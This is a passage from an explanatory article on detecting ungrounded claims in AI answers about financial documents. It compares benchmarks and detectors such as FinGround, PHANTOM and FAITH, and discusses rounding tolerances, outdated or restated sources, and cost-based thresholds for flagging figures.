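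The full system also searches for evidence and rewrites ungrounded claims. Guo and colleagues tested it on FinQA (multi-step calculations from earnings reports), TAT-QA (tables combined with text) and FinanceBench (150 questions about company filings). Each cell gives the percentage of claims that were ungrounded, then the percentage of answers that were correct:

| System | FinQA | TAT-QA | FinanceBench |
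|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with written reasoning | 18.6 / 73.4 | 15.2 / 77.1 | 22.4 / 65.2 |
| FinGround | 3.6 / 75.1 | 3.8 / 78.3 | 4.9 / 67.9 |
| FinGround without claim types | 7.2 / 74.8 | 8.1 / 77.9 | 11.7 / 66.3 |

The share of ungrounded claims fell by at least three quarters, but the share of correct answers rose by only 1 to 3 points. Removing an unsupported claim evidently seldom produces the right answer. Part of the drop in ungrounded claims came from better search. When GPT-4o received the same passages as FinGround on FinQA, its rate of ungrounded claims fell from 18.6 to 11.3 percent, still about three times FinGround's rate.

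The researchers adapted two general detectors to test whether FinGround's advantage came only from financial training data. HHEM received 500 financial examples and improved from 76.3 to 81.7 percent F1. SelfCheckGPT, which compares an answer with several others from the same model, received 1,000 and improved from 72.8 to 79.4 percent. They still trailed FinGround by 9.7 and 12.0 points.

This comparison favours FinGround because it had more data, with 3,200 examples. The researchers project that with equal data the gaps would shrink to 5.2 and 7.6 points, assuming that each doubling of the data brings half the gain of the previous one. That assumption is doubtful for HHEM, because they used its examples only to adjust the threshold, which soon stops benefiting from more data. The last row of the table is better evidence that sorting claims by type helps, since removing the types at least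 doubled the rate of ungrounded claims.

### Does reasoning help most with arithmetic?

FinGround leaves the arithmetic to formulas. A general model has to do it either in its internal layers or in writing, and Liu and colleagues measured the difference on 1,000 FinanceBench answers, half of them ungrounded. The table gives macro F1 without and with reasoning, with the earlier results on DROP and the other sets for comparison:

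| Model | FinanceBench | DROP | Average gain on the other five sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 56.7 → 83.0 | 52.3 → 76.2 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 69.6 → 86.6 | 70.6 → 80.1 | 5.3 |
| HDM-4B-RL | 57.8 → 84.5 | 50.9 → 74.4 | 3.3 |

All three models gained the most from reasoning on FinanceBench. The small detectors that return only a score did hardly better there than guessing. HHEM was right 50.6 percent of the time, AlignScore 50.4 percent and MiniCheck-7B 54.7 percent. A two-stage system for company filings therefore can't simply use one of them as its first stage.

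Arithmetic may not be the whole explanation, because a judge also has to find the right row and column, and writing out its steps could help with that too. The paper doesn't report separate results for lookups and calculations. Reasoning also helps only if the model can do the arithmetic, which the much smaller ThinknCheck mostly couldn't.

The gain seems smaller on PHANTOM, a benchmark of long filings. The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B had an F1 of 88.2 percent and the non-reasoning version 84.8 percent, according to *PHANTOM (NeurIPS 2025)*, a blog summary of the benchmark (Thrift, 2026). The two versions are separately trained models, so the comparison is less direct than switching one model between modes.

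Training on explanations can help with financial text that involves little arithmetic. *K-FinHallu* fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to sort a Korean financial chatbot's replies into faithful answers, hallucinations, and justified or unjustified refusals. Accuracy was 82.2 percent when the model learned only the labels and 89.6 percent when it also learned to write a short rationale, in which it first checks whether the documents contain an answer and then assesses the reply. The largest gain was in classifying refusals, from 43.3 to 75.0 percent.

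Agand's detector, a model with 3 billion parameters, gives its verdict in a single token and can explain it afterwards. Agand reports that it finds errors better than models with more than 70 billion parameters, in under 50 milliseconds. But it checks answers that come with the code that calculated them, so much of the reasoning is already in its input. In training, a single verdict token has little influence on the loss when a long explanation follows, so Agand gave that token much more weight.

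### What the financial benchmarks measure

Ji, Seyler and colleagues (2025) built the *PHANTOM* benchmark from real filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They paired each question with a correct or a hallucinated answer and embedded the relevant passage in contexts of up to 30,000 tokens. They found that models without special training struggle to detect errors in these long documents, and that fine-tuning on the benchmark's data is a promising remedy.

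A detector can do fairly well on PHANTOM without reading the source, because the hallucinated answers tend to be longer. *Beyond Binary Detection* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) reports that they average 76.5 words, compared with 35.0 for the correct answers. Three quarters of the hallucinated answers have at least 55 words and three quarters of the correct ones have at most 55, so flagging every answer longer than 55 words would give a balanced accuracy of about 75 percent. A model fine-tuned on these data might learn to measure length.

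Chen and colleagues also generated new errors of nine types and tested whether a prompted language model could detect them. It missed 6.8 percent of the numerical errors and 38.2 percent of the reasoning errors, so changed figures aren't necessarily the hardest errors to catch. A revised prompt raised overall accuracy from 80.2 to 95.6 percent, but flagging every answer would have scored about 89 percent, because that share of the test answers was hallucinated. The revised prompt also included the correct answer, which a detector in live use wouldn't have.

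In *FAITH*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested models on producing figures, not on detecting ungrounded ones. They hid numbers in the annual reports of large US companies and asked models to restore them from the tables and surrounding text. Llama-3.3-70B was scored correct 37.0 percent of the time, and would have reached 57.7 percent without errors of scale, such as "$150" for "$150 million".

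One hidden figure was the $20.2 million that a fund paid for its stake in a shopping centre. To recover it, a model had to divide the reported share of the mortgage by the ownership percentage, subtract the result from the purchase price, and take 90 percent of the remainder. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 took 90 percent of the full price and answered $55.9 million. A detector would have to work through the same steps to accept the right figure.

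Some financial systems extract facts from a filing and store them in a database. *FinReflectKG* (Kumar, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested whether showing a detector these facts alongside the text helps, using 755 answers about annual reports, of which 68 percent were grounded. Scores are Matthews correlation coefficients, which are 0 for verdicts unrelated to the labels and 1 for perfect ones. Adding the facts lowered the score of the best judge, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, from 0.51 to 0.21, and that of LettuceDetect from 0.34 to 0.05.

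The extracted facts contained errors, most often the wrong period, and the judges tended to favor them over the text. The size of the drop is hard to interpret because annotators also marked an answer as hallucinated if the extracted fact behind it was wrong. Still, it seems safer to give a detector the original table than an unchecked extraction.

A bank's customer chatbot may make different mistakes from a tool that reads filings. *K-FinHallu* describes a live service with 224 confirmed hallucinations, of which only 22 were wrong numbers. Another 73 were invented details, and in 65 cases the chatbot answered although its documents didn't contain the answer. Operators of such services should therefore test for unsupported answers at least as carefully as for wrong numbers.

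### How much rounding to allow

A detector that checks calculations needs an explicit rule for rounding. The kettle maker's table is in whole millions, so revenue of 414 could be anything from 413.5 to 414.5, and 360 anything from 359.5 to 360.5. True growth could therefore be anywhere from 14.7 to 15.3 percent. The same rounding matters much more for operating income because the figures are smaller. The table implies a fall of 15.6 percent, but the true fall could be anywhere from 13.5 to 17.6 percent.

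The table's rounded figures are consistent with an answer that gives revenue growth as 15.2 percent, but they don't support it over 15.0. A strict operator should accept only the growth rate calculated from the table, rounded to as many digits as the answer uses. An operator who also wants to accept rates that the company calculated from unrounded accounts should allow any rate consistent with the rounded figures. A fixed tolerance of 0.5 percent of the result doesn't reliably implement either policy, because it would accept growth of 15.07 percent but reject 15.2.

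Guo and colleagues give an example in which their system rewrote a claim to say that a margin had improved by 1.2 percentage points. They count this as an error because the source's figures give 1.1. But those figures are rounded to the nearest $100 million and are compatible with any improvement from 0.9 to 1.4 points, so the claim is an error under the strict rule but not under the lenient one.

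Figures copied from a table need no such allowance. Half a percent of $42.3 billion is about $210 million, which would be a serious misstatement, and FinGround sensibly requires an exact match for these claims. The detector should still treat "$1,230 million" and "$1.23 billion" as equal. *FAITH* does this by converting both figures to the same unit and rounding them to the precision of the less precise one. But it determines precision from the last nonzero digit, so an answer of "$1 billion" would match anything from about $0.5 billion to $1.5 billion. A detector using this rule should limit how coarse an answer may be.

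Small numerical errors remain hard to catch. On 50 claims whose wrong values were within 5 percent of the right ones, FinGround's recall fell to about 71 percent. Numerical tolerance thresholds caught 89 percent of such errors but raised the false-positive rate by 8.3 percentage points.

### Outdated and restated sources

Suppose a bank cuts its savings rate from 4.2 to 3.8 percent on June 1, but its search component still retrieves the May rate sheet, so the chatbot answers 4.2 percent. The answer is wrong but grounded in the retrieved document, and a good detector will give it a hallucination score near zero. Lowering the threshold won't help, because the error is in the source. In the service that *K-FinHallu* describes, assessors counted outdated documents as a separate kind of error from hallucinations.

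The bank can store the dates between which each document is valid and exclude expired documents from the search before the detector runs. It can also have the chatbot state the date of the rate sheet, so customers can see if the figure is old.

Companies also restate earlier results, so two filings can give different revenue for the same year. Restated figures caused 31 percent of FinGround's false alarms. When FinGround rewrites a claim, it uses the most recent filing and flags the conflict. This is reasonable if the user asks what revenue was in 2024, but not if they ask what the company reported at the time. To determine which figure applies, the detector needs the user's question and each figure's filing date.

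### A research draft and a client statement

The cost rule gives very different thresholds for the same detector in different uses. Suppose that in an internal research draft, a false alarm costs $5 of an analyst's time and a missed error costs $20, because someone usually corrects the error before it does harm. The threshold is 5 / (5 + 20) = 0.2. In a statement to a client, a false alarm might cost $20, because a compliance officer has to check the figure, and a missed error might cost $1,980 in corrections and complaints. The threshold is then 20 / (20 + 1,980) = 0.01.

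The table compares the costs for 100 figures that each have a 5 percent chance of being ungrounded:

| Use | Threshold | Cost of letting through | Cost of flagging | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research draft | 0.2 | $100 | $475 | Let through |
| Client statement | 0.01 | $9,900 | $1,900 | Flag |

A threshold of 0.01 works only if the scores are accurate near zero, and an operator can't assume they are, because Guo and colleagues have not formally tested FinGround's calibration. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of unflagged figures are ungrounded, people would have to check 299 of them and find no errors.

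Even a good detector leaves some risk in a long statement. If 5 percent of figures are ungrounded and the detector catches 90 percent of those, about 0.5 percent of the figures it passes are wrong. A statement with 20 such figures has roughly a 10 percent chance of containing an error, if errors are independent. The expected cost is about $210, while having the compliance officer check all 20 figures would cost $400.

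In a four-week trial of FinGround, citations of the exact table cell let 24 analysts verify claims in seconds instead of minutes. If this cut the cost of a check from $20 to $2, the firm should have a person check all 20 figures, for a total of $40. Guo and colleagues likewise recommend human verification of all numerical claims where small errors have serious consequences.

The analysts most valued explanations that stated the specific conflict, such as $4.2 billion in the source and $4.8 billion in the answer. They reported 27 missed errors in 1,847 questions, more than half of them in calculated figures. They probably overlooked others, since nobody checked every answer independently.

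A financial firm may have to keep written rationales whether or not they are useful. Guo and colleagues write that the EU's AI Act requires human oversight with interpretable outputs for high-risk financial systems. Zhang and colleagues cite guidance from Singapore's financial regulator on managing the risks of AI models. Neither paper establishes that a regulator requires a written rationale for every groundedness verdict, so a firm should check the rules that apply to its own service. For its own audits, storing the source version, table cells, formula and rounding rule behind each verdict would help. Another person can use these to repeat the calculation, whereas a rationale may misrepresent how the detector reached its verdict.
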